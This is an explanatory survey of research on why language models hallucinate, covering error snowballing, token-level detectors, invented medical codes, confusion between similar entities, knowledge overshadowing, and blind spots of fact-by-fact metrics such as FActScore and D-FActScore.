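The best-known study of this effect is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). It used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number is prime, whether a US senator ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that answer was wrong, the models produced an explanation to match. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product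 is 9685. In a new conversation, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false explanations when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

The right answer to these follow-up questions was normally "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" could explain some of the rejections. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors on senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Both models are now obsolete, and current models often reason before they answer.

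Later studies differ on how far the effect extends to ordinary writing. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, then falsified the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. In the later sentences, 91.2% of the facts were correct after a falsified opening and 90.8% after the original one. Accuracy fell with length, from about 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones, but the researchers attribute this to the model using up the facts it recalls most reliably.

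They also found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts, which they call weak, but its effect is larger than that suggests. If 9% of facts are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that a fact is wrong about 18% of the time when the one before it is wrong, and about 8% of the time when the one before it is correct.

Chakrabarti reports a similar pattern. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, where about half of claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim, compared with 29% after a supported one. The title *Reliability Scales Inversely* is misleading because larger models still made fewer errors overall. On one set of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest model to 75% in the largest.

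Clusters alone don't prove that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject or come from one sentence with one wrong word in it. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer the models, as they wrote, away from tokens on which the two disagreed more than usual. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, which is better evidence, but the stronger model may have contributed some of its own knowledge. A Claude model with web search judged the claims, and no human checked them.

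The experiments are consistent with each other if the effect of a mistake depends on whether later statements rely on it. A model that has wrongly said 9677 is not prime has to give a false factor to explain why, but a model that has given the wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford can still list his films correctly.

In long tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect at the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by the fifteenth. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no more resistant. The planted errors did not affect models that reasoned before each answer.

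But reasoning doesn't always protect a model from errors already in its context. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle. Even after correctly judging the draft to be wrong, some models did much worse than they did without it, while others recovered fully. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult science questions with wrong answers already in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers, and seeing earlier answers made the models more confident even when the answers were incorrect.

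An early mistake can be especially harmful in software that researches a topic over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced which false claims supported later ones. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain of false claims occurred in the first third of the work.

### Detectors that mark individual tokens

Developers can train a separate model to mark the wrong tokens instead of relying on a model's probabilities. Other detectors read the internal activations of the model that wrote the text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a method for training small detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four existing models marked mistakes in mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers combined their marks, giving more weight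 to the more reliable models. The detectors learned to give every token a score between 0 and 1. Because most tokens are correct, the training gave extra weight to the wrong ones.

The researchers measured success with F1, a score up to 100 that combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. The detectors scored between 60 and 69 on four mathematics tests. The smallest detector's score rose from below 10 before training to above 61, and it beat QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the detectors, scoring 68 to 76. On solutions without errors, the detectors left 89% to 99% of the tokens unmarked.

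The detectors did less well on unfamiliar material. The largest one scored 65 on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to one set of mathematics problems but 41 on Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On two sets of programming tasks it scored 49 and 41, and adding programming examples to the training raised these scores to 74 and 70. GPT-5 and o3 produced the reference labels for mathematics, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced those for programming. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with those models, although human raters judged the labels to be good. TokenHD also covers faulty reasoning. A detector can sometimes find a wrong step in a calculation from the text alone, but it would need the source to find the error in "Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2021."

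### Invented codes in medical records

Identification codes are an extreme case, because one wrong digit can make a code refer to something else or to nothing. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. When the models wrote the codes from memory, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US edition. Counting each different code only once, the share was 19% to 55%, because many of the invented codes appeared just a few times. The models had the most trouble with short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCH and RDW.

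The study reports that the Claude models tended to produce codes that look like SNOMED codes, or real ones that are out of date. GPT-5.2 more often used another catalogue, LOINC, and sometimes gave the right LOINC code for the test, which is a wrong answer to the request but hardly invented. The study doesn't measure whether the false codes are only a digit or two off.

The check digit also can't show whether the malformed codes were near misses or random strings of digits. Every SNOMED code ends in a digit calculated from the others, and in most of the tests this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the malformed codes. A code with a single digit changed would always fail this check, but so would about nine out of ten random strings.

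Software can automatically reject invented codes but not a wrong year, since 2021 is as valid a year as 2019. Giving the models a short list of real codes to choose from almost eliminated the invented ones. GPT-5.2 produced none, and each Claude model produced one. But the codes they chose were often still wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 25% of the correct labels with the list, compared with 55% from memory.

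## Why do models mix up people and things that resemble each other?

A summary that calls Anna Berg a physicist in Bergen uses only words from the Berg source, but it attaches them to the wrong person. Models make similar mistakes when they answer from memory, for instance by crediting an obscure film to a famous director. The two mistakes probably have different causes. A model summarising the source has to keep track of which Berg is which. Naming the film's director instead requires it to retrieve a fact that appeared in few training texts, while a related name may have appeared in many.

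### Three kinds of confusion

In the example of the physicist in Bergen, the summary swaps two entities that both appear in the source, so anyone who compares the two texts can find the error.

Models can merge two entities that share a name. Suppose a chatbot searches the web for a chemist called Anna Berg and also finds a page about a ski jumper with the same name. If it then describes a prize-winning chemist who competed at the Olympics, it has merged two people into one. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested for this by asking models, for example, where Michael Jordan was educated and giving them documents about several people of that name. The leading models of the time often combined facts about different people or left it unclear which person the answer referred to. A merged biography is hard to check because each statement in it can be true of someone with that name.

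Merging can also happen without any documents. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system that collects facts from a language model and tries to identify which names refer to the same entity. The system wrongly merged two women called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart. It also merged GSettings, an interface that Linux programs use for their settings, with dconf, the software that usually stores those settings. Their names are completely different, but the two are closely associated.

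A model can also replace a little-known entity with a better-known one from memory. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. It named Kaplan, who wrote a much more famous paper on scaling laws.

### False accusations against a reporter and a musician

When Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Germany, looked himself up by name and location in Microsoft's Copilot, it falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, someone involved in a prison escape and a mortician who exploited grieving women, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* (2024). Bernklau had reported on trials at the district court in Tübingen for decades, and he suspects that Copilot combined his name with the crimes in his reports. If so, it mixed up a reporter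 with the defendants he wrote about. Microsoft managed to delete the entries only temporarily, and prosecutors declined to bring charges.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost work because of a similar error. In late 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his December concert after a Google search produced an AI-generated summary with the false claim that he had been convicted of serious sex-related crimes. The information was about another person, from Newfoundland (Godin, *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*). MacIsaac told The Globe and Mail that he feared for his safety (*Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation*, 2025). He has since sued Google for defamation (OECD, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, 2026).

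### How a model ties attributes to names

To say which Berg works in Bergen, a model has to connect "Bergen" with "Anne". Researchers call this binding. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, the token's activations. A mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the activations of earlier tokens, so the information that connects a name with an attribute has to pass through these activations.

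Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, looked for these connections in nine open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A typical request listed four people with something that each of them loves: ale for Ann, jam for Joe, pie for Pete and tea for Tim. It then asked what Tim loves. The researchers found three ways in which the models arrived at an answer:

- By position: Tim is in the fourth pair, so the answer is the drink or food in the fourth pair.
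- By name: the answer is whatever stands in the same pair as "Tim".
- By a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step of the computation has already set up.

The pointer is needed because attention only uses information from the current and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later. To answer a question such as "Who loves tea?", the model therefore needs another way to retrieve "Tim".

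To separate the three, the researchers ran a model on a second list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token of this question into the run on the first list. If those activations carry a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair of the first list. If they carry the name "Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they carry a pointer to the answer, it should answer "pie".

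In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the position, name and pointer indicate. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is larger for groups in the middle of the list. The weights w come from fitting the formula to a model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the probabilities of a small Gemma model. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 from treating every group as equally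 likely.

The experiment forced the three signals to disagree, so it can't show how often ordinary requests cause a swap. It does suggest that a source with two Bergs should cause little trouble, and that swaps are more likely in a report that introduces twenty people, especially in the middle of the list, where the model may give one person a neighbour's attributes. When the researchers added filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the position signal almost vanished for most of the first half of the list, and the name signal weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may explain the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text.

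Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether one token can hold information about two entities. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained a simple classifier to read each character's trait from the activations. The activations for one character also contained the previous character's trait, stored in a different form. The model used this information to say who came after Alice in the list, but not to say which character was tall. Changing the activations at Alice's own words altered its answer about who was tall, but changing them at the next character's words did not, so a model can hold the right information without using it.

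This limitation causes errors on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." A reader can easily work out that Bob prepares drinks, but the word "food" has to carry one link to Alice and another to Bob. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when it had to complete such statements without reasoning first. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also regularly made mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when the same facts came in four separate sentences, so the errors came from the sentence structure rather than the number of facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the original sentences, which suggests that newer models can work around the problem.

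Binding an attribute to a name doesn't distinguish between two people who share that name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether the activations for different mentions of one entity cluster together and stay apart from those for its namesakes. In five models, scores analogous to precision and recall ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect grouping. The models usually separated namesakes, but the clusters overlapped enough that the models could still confuse some of them.

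### Knowledge overshadowing

Errors from memory need a different explanation, because the request may contain only one of the two entities. When Zhang and colleagues asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. The answer fits "famous", "researcher" and "machine learning", but not "African". They call this knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association suppresses a rarer one, so the model gives the answer that fits the common one.

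Their definition compares two sets of training statements that share most of their wording. Suppose 100 training texts give the year of Anna Berg's prize and 10 give the year of Anne's. Each text has the form of a question with an answer:

Anna: Y_a | [X_share ⊙ x_a]

Anne: Y_b | [X_share ⊙ x_b]

X_share is the shared part of the prompt, "In which year did … Berg win the Holm Prize". The distinguishing parts are x_a, "Anna", and x_b, "Anne", and the symbol ⊙ means inserting the distinguishing part into the gap. The answers are Y_a, 2019, and Y_b, 2021. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers 2019 to the question about Anne, as if her first name were missing.

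To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues divide the hallucination rate HR by the recall rate RR:

R = HR / RR = p(Y_a | [X_share ⊙ x_b]) / p(Y_a | [X_share ⊙ x_a])

If the model answers 2019, Anna's year, in 27% of runs about Anne and in 90% of runs about Anna, R is 0.3. R is 0 if the model never answers 2019 for Anne, and 1 if it answers 2019 equally often for both.

The study relates R to three quantities:

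- Relative popularity, P = m/n, where m and n are the numbers of training statements about the more and the less common case. In the Berg example P is 100/10 = 10.
- Relative length, L = (len(X_share) + len(x_b)) / len(x_b), which compares the length of the whole prompt in tokens with the length of its distinguishing part.
- Model size, S, the number of parameters.

With the other two held constant, R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

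R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set how steeply R rises, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which the fitted lines reach zero. Because of the logarithm, going from 2:1 to 10:1 in popularity adds as much to R as going from 10:1 to 50:1, since both are fivefold increases.

Users who add identifying details to a question should get fewer confusions, because those details lower L. If every word counts as one token, the question about Anne has nine shared words and one distinguishing word, so L is 10. In "In which year did Anne Berg, the physicist in Bergen, win the Holm Prize", five words distinguish her, so L falls to 14/5, or 2.8, and the law predicts fewer answers of 2019.

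### How well does the law hold?

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens, so they could set the popularity ratio exactly, from 2:1 to 100:1, and the length ratio from 1:1 to 100:1. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R varied linearly with the logarithm of the popularity ratio, the length ratio and the model size. The training data contained no false statements, so the errors can't have come from copying misinformation.

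They then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language, including questions about places, times and the order of events. The lines fitted to the artificial data predicted R on these tasks with an average relative error of 8%, for instance 0.54 where the measured value was 0.50. They also found that more frequent facts tended to overshadow rarer ones in OLMo, a model with public training data.

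The evidence for large commercial models is much weaker. Nobody outside the companies can count the statements in their training data, so the researchers could change only the length of the prompt. They told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat into the box in Schrödinger's thought experiment, which normally starts with a living cat. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When a longer description of the box made "dead" a smaller part of the text, it answered 50%. This fits the law, but it is a single example.

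Even when a model's data is public, popularity is hard to count because real texts express the same fact in many ways. The formulas also can't hold for every ratio, because once the model gives the common answer to almost every prompt, R has little room to rise while the logarithm keeps growing. The study's theory is weaker than its experiments. It derives a bound on how well a model generalises from the popular statements, and the bound improves as P and L grow. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the model applies the popular pattern too widely.

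The finding about size is that, when models train on the same lopsided data, the common case overshadows the rarer one more in larger models. But in practice, larger models usually train on more data and learn many more of the rare facts, and the larger Qwen3 models in Chakrabarti's study made fewer errors overall. A follow-up study, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), keeps popularity as the fundamental cause but adds the size of the training set and the share of the training error that comes from rarer facts as factors.

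If overshadowing means that the model ignores part of the prompt, software can counteract it by comparing the model's predictions with and without that part. The method from Zhang and colleagues, CoDA, hides a token suspected of being overshadowed and scores most candidate answers like this:

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

X is the full prompt, and X′ is the prompt with the token hidden. Suppose a model gives 2019 a probability of 0.5 and 2021 a probability of 0.4 when "Anne" is in the prompt, and 0.8 and 0.1 when the name is hidden. The year 2019 scores log(0.5/0.8), which is negative, and 2021 scores log(0.4/0.1), which is positive, so the software picks 2021. On the researchers' artificial test, CoDA raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 21.6% to 49.5%. The gain is some evidence that the rarer fact was still in the model, but about half of the answers remained wrong.

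### Is the wrong answer usually the more famous one?

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by its number of Wikipedia pages in different languages, and the association between two entities by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were more popular than the right answer, depending on the topic. Between 20% and 40% were mentioned alongside the film, song or player in more articles than the right answer was. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

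The 40% to 70% range is less striking than it sounds. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the right answers to other questions, about half of them would be more popular than the truth. The medians for ChatGPT's wrong answers show that the pull towards fame depends on the topic:

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
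| Popularity of the wrong answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Articles shared with the right answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Articles shared with the wrong answer given | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |

For films, the typical wrong answer was more obscure than the right one. For basketball, where accuracy was lowest, the model repeatedly answered with well-known cities, and 100 wrong answers contained only about 13 different places. The figures on association are better evidence that related names influence the wrong answers, because a director chosen at random would rarely appear in more articles with a film than its real director does. In all six models, wrong answers about films and songs also tended to receive higher probabilities when they were more strongly associated with the question. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 showed the same tendency.

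An earlier study by Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, seems to contradict this. They looked at facts that Llama 2 7B got right with one wording of the question and wrong with another. They sorted about 200 errors by hand into wrong entities, uncertain replies and irrelevant replies, and found no significant link between the type of error and the popularity of the subject. Each of the four popularity groups contained between 26 and 28 wrong entities. Less popular subjects showed only a weak tendency to produce more errors overall.

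However, Jiang and colleagues measured the fame of the subject in the question, while Ni and colleagues measured the fame of the answer. Both results would hold if a model named overly famous directors equally often for well-known and little-known films. The 2024 study does show that popularity can't fully explain the errors, since the same model could produce the same fact when the prompt was worded differently. The right answer ranked first at an intermediate layer in about 78% of the successful runs and 31% of the failed ones. Most failed runs went wrong at the retrieval stage, although in some the right answer surfaced and later layers suppressed it.

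Famous subjects pose a separate risk because models associate them strongly with many things. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may write that he was born there instead of in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and contrasts it with the statement that Obama studied in Chicago, which it treats as correct. That statement is also false, since he taught law there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

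To find such errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. Of the 8,787 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, 16% were associated hallucinations. For the least popular subjects, 95% of answers were wrong, but hardly any of these errors were associated hallucinations. For the most popular subjects, 48% of answers were wrong, and almost a third of these errors were associated hallucinations. Inside the model, associated hallucinations closely resembled correct recall. The test shows that they relied on the subject's name, but not that a particular association, such as Obama with Chicago, caused the error.

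A model can also confuse two people even when it has the facts to tell them apart. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many of the cases where a model chose the wrong name, it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

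Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a theorem that a model favors the association that is more frequent in its training data. A model asked whether Fermi or Einstein is the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still pick Einstein because his name is so closely tied to the theory. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't favor either candidate, which comes close to assuming the result.

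### Features linked to swapped names

Some researchers look for confusion in the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, applied one with 131,072 features to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024. For each feature they calculated how much it raised the score of a wrong token relative to the correct one:

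C = s × w · (U_wrong − U_correct)

Here s is the feature's strength, w is the direction in which it pushes the activations, and the two U vectors are the directions that make the wrong token and the correct token more likely, respectively.

Two of the high-scoring features were active when the model gave wrong names. One was most active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, and nine of its ten strongest activations came from hallucinated answers. The other was active when the model confused Tolkien with Rowling or Steve Jobs with Bill Gates, and all ten of its strongest activations came from hallucinations. The people in each pair are known for similar things and often appear in the same texts, which fits the findings on association.

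Chen and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their description of such features as driving hallucinations. They chose the features partly because the strongest examples were hallucinations, so the high shares are not surprising. The score C estimates a feature's direct effect on the output, but switching the feature off and checking whether the model then gives the right name would be a convincing test. They present that kind of intervention as a promising direction. The analysis also covers only one model, and other models may not have the same features.

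### Names one letter away from another word

One question is how far similar spelling alone, as in "Anna" and "Anne", can mislead a model. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real human names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, resembles Albania, and the surname Adomite resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into pairs of short sentences that could be about either a person or a thing, such as a sentence about finding traces of Adomite at a work site, and asked 12 models to pick out personal information.

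When people's names resembled those of other things, such as places or minerals, the models recognised 20% to 40% fewer of them than of common American first names. GPT-5 recognised 97% of the common names and 87% of those resembling places, but only 12% of those resembling minerals. GPT-5-mini recognised 58% of the mineral group, and newer generations of models generally did better than older ones. The models could treat the same name as a person in one sentence and as a thing in another with a similar structure.

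People found the test hard too. In a survey of 204 volunteers that focused on names models often got wrong, respondents recognised 66% of the ambiguous names as human, compared with 97% of the common ones. For names resembling minerals, the figure was 33%. With so little context, treating "Adomite" as a mineral is a reasonable guess. The test measures how often models mistake a person for a thing, so it provides little evidence of how often they would mistake Anna for Anne.

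The models did considerably better when the researchers added a warning about unusual names to the prompt, along with one worked example in which "Italys" was a woman's name. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 83% of the mineral-like names, up from 33%. The example closely resembled the test, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which names will cause trouble.

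## Can a passage be false when each statement in it checks out?

Suppose a model summarises the Berg source as "Berg is a chemist in Oslo. She won the Holm Prize in 2021." The source mentions a Berg who is a chemist in Oslo and another Berg who won the prize in 2021, so a checker that looks up each statement separately can find support for both. The passage is false because the chemist won in 2019. Many automatic methods for scoring long texts check statements separately, so they can miss this kind of error.

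### Scoring a text fact by fact

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that even single sentences are often mixed, with 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT containing both supported and unsupported information. They therefore split a text into atomic facts and calculate the share that a trusted knowledge source supports.

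"Anna Berg, a chemist, won the Holm Prize in 2020" might split into "Anna Berg is a chemist", "Anna Berg won the Holm Prize" and "Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2020". The Berg source supports two of the three, so the sentence scores 67%. The general formula is:

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ [C supports a], summed over every fact a in A_y

FActScore(M) = the average of f(y) over the requests that model M answers

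Here y is a response, A_y is the list of its atomic facts, |A_y| is the number of facts in that list, and C is the knowledge source. The square bracket equals 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if not. Requests that the model declines don't count, so a model can raise its score by abstaining. It can also raise its score by stating only facts it is likely to get right.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the FActScore formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, although equal weighting means that a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a false criminal conviction. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three. Chiang and Lee (2024), in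 *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, point out that the method also assumes a passage is true if every fact in it is true.

In 2023, human annotators using this method scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. Because labelling cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues built automatic versions. The best version for each system came within 2 points of the human score, but no version was best for all three. One was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT and 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI.

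### Two men called Dick Hanley

When Chiang and Lee asked Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley, it gave 1936 as his year of birth and 1970 as his year of death. The birth year belongs to a swimmer of that name, and the death year to an American football coach with the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact in the paragraph for one man or the other, so its FActScore is 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died at about 34.

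To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and five models each wrote a biography using only those passages and citing them. The passages came with titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which should have helped the models tell the people apart. Citations don't prevent this error, because each one can point to a page that supports the statement about a different person with the same name.

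Chiang and Lee's corrected score, D-FActScore, first sorts the atomic facts into groups. Two facts belong together if a reader with no other knowledge would think they concern the same person. Each group is then matched with the one person on Wikipedia who fits it best, and only that person's page can support its facts:

D-FActScore(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σᵢ Σ [Cᵢ* supports a], summed over every fact a in group i, and then over all groups

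Cᵢ* is the part of the knowledge source about the person matched with group i. In the Berg summary at the start of this section, a reader would take both statements to be about one woman, so they form one group. Whether that group is matched with Anna or Anne, Cᵢ* supports only one of the two statements, so the score falls from 100% to 50%.

Three annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models:

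| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop in points | People a reader could tell apart | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account of each person, while Llama almost always wrote what looked like a single person's life. FActScore ranks Llama above Tulu because Llama copied more sentences from the passages, but D-FActScore ranks Tulu above Llama.

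One of the mixed biographies is about John Hemming, a British historian and explorer born in Vancouver in 1935. It also gives him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. The biography scores 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

The study's abstract overstates the results by reporting a gap of over 10% for four open models. The annotators labelled biographies from only two of those models, and the drop for Tulu was below 10 points. When Chiang and Lee scored all 500 names automatically, the gaps for the four models ranged from about 2 to 11 points. Automatic scoring also gave higher scores than the annotators on the same biographies, 86.4% instead of 78.4% for Llama, so it probably misses some of the mixing.

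Fame mattered less when models worked from passages than it does when they answer from memory. When the passages covered several people and a model wrote about only one, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in 45% to 55% of cases.

All five models date from 2023, so these rates can't be applied to current ones. Newer models still confuse similar people, as the 2026 test with pairs of scientists showed, but that test supplied no documents. The metric's weakness doesn't depend on the model. *FactCorrector* (2026) still defines a fact as supported if any passage in the knowledge source supports it, so the Hanley paragraph would pass.

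### True statements, false story

A passage can also be false even when it combines true facts about the right entities. Chiang and Lee give the example of a claim that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Japan's highest mountain is Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first, and D-FActScore doesn't check that causal link.

The order of events can mislead in the same way. "Anne Berg won the Holm Prize, and later Anna won it too" names two real winners in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in which they happened in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves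 him, and she then goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

FActScore separated true summaries from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini did better, at 0.64, when it simply compared the whole summary with the source. Zheng and colleagues then added a check on order:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

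S_E is the share of events that the source supports, and S_D is the share of descriptions that it supports. Descriptions are facts that have no place in a sequence, such as someone's profession. S_EO is the share of event pairs in the right order, and α is the proportion of facts that are events. For the sentence about Anne and Anna, S_E is 1 but S_EO is 0, so the score is 0.

DoveScore reached an AUROC of 0.65, well above FActScore but hardly better than comparing the whole texts. Its AUROC fell to 0.58 when only 5% to 15% of the pairs were out of order. These results come from a small model released in 2024, and stronger models may follow a plot better.

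### Rewriting facts so that they stand alone

A program that cuts a fact out of a passage can put some of the context back if the fact loses its meaning without it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a page about a different Ann Jansson can seem to support the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" rules that page out. Adding her date of birth and club would be too much, because few pages about her football career would confirm every detail.

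A molecular fact should therefore identify its subject unambiguously while adding as little as possible. Gunjal and Durrett define the minimal rewording as the one that the most documents would support, among those that are clear enough. To produce such facts, they first asked GPT-4 Turbo whether several people shared the name and what detail would distinguish them, such as a profession or birth year. The model then added that detail to the claim.

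They tested this on 726 claims from the AmbigBio biographies. A judgement counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, rested on a page about the right person. They compared molecular facts with plain atomic facts, with a simple request to make each claim stand alone, and with the rewriting step of SAFE, a checker that uses Google Search:

| Form of the claim | Average length in words | Correct judgements | Correct on unsupported claims |
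|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Simple rewriting | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Molecular facts were best at exposing unsupported claims, but the checker still accepted about 61% of those claims. Simple rewriting was slightly more accurate overall, but it often added too much. In a sample of 25 claims per method, human reviewers found unnecessary additions in 56% of the simple rewritings and 24% of the molecular facts. They found none in SAFE's rewritings, but 76% of those claims were still ambiguous.

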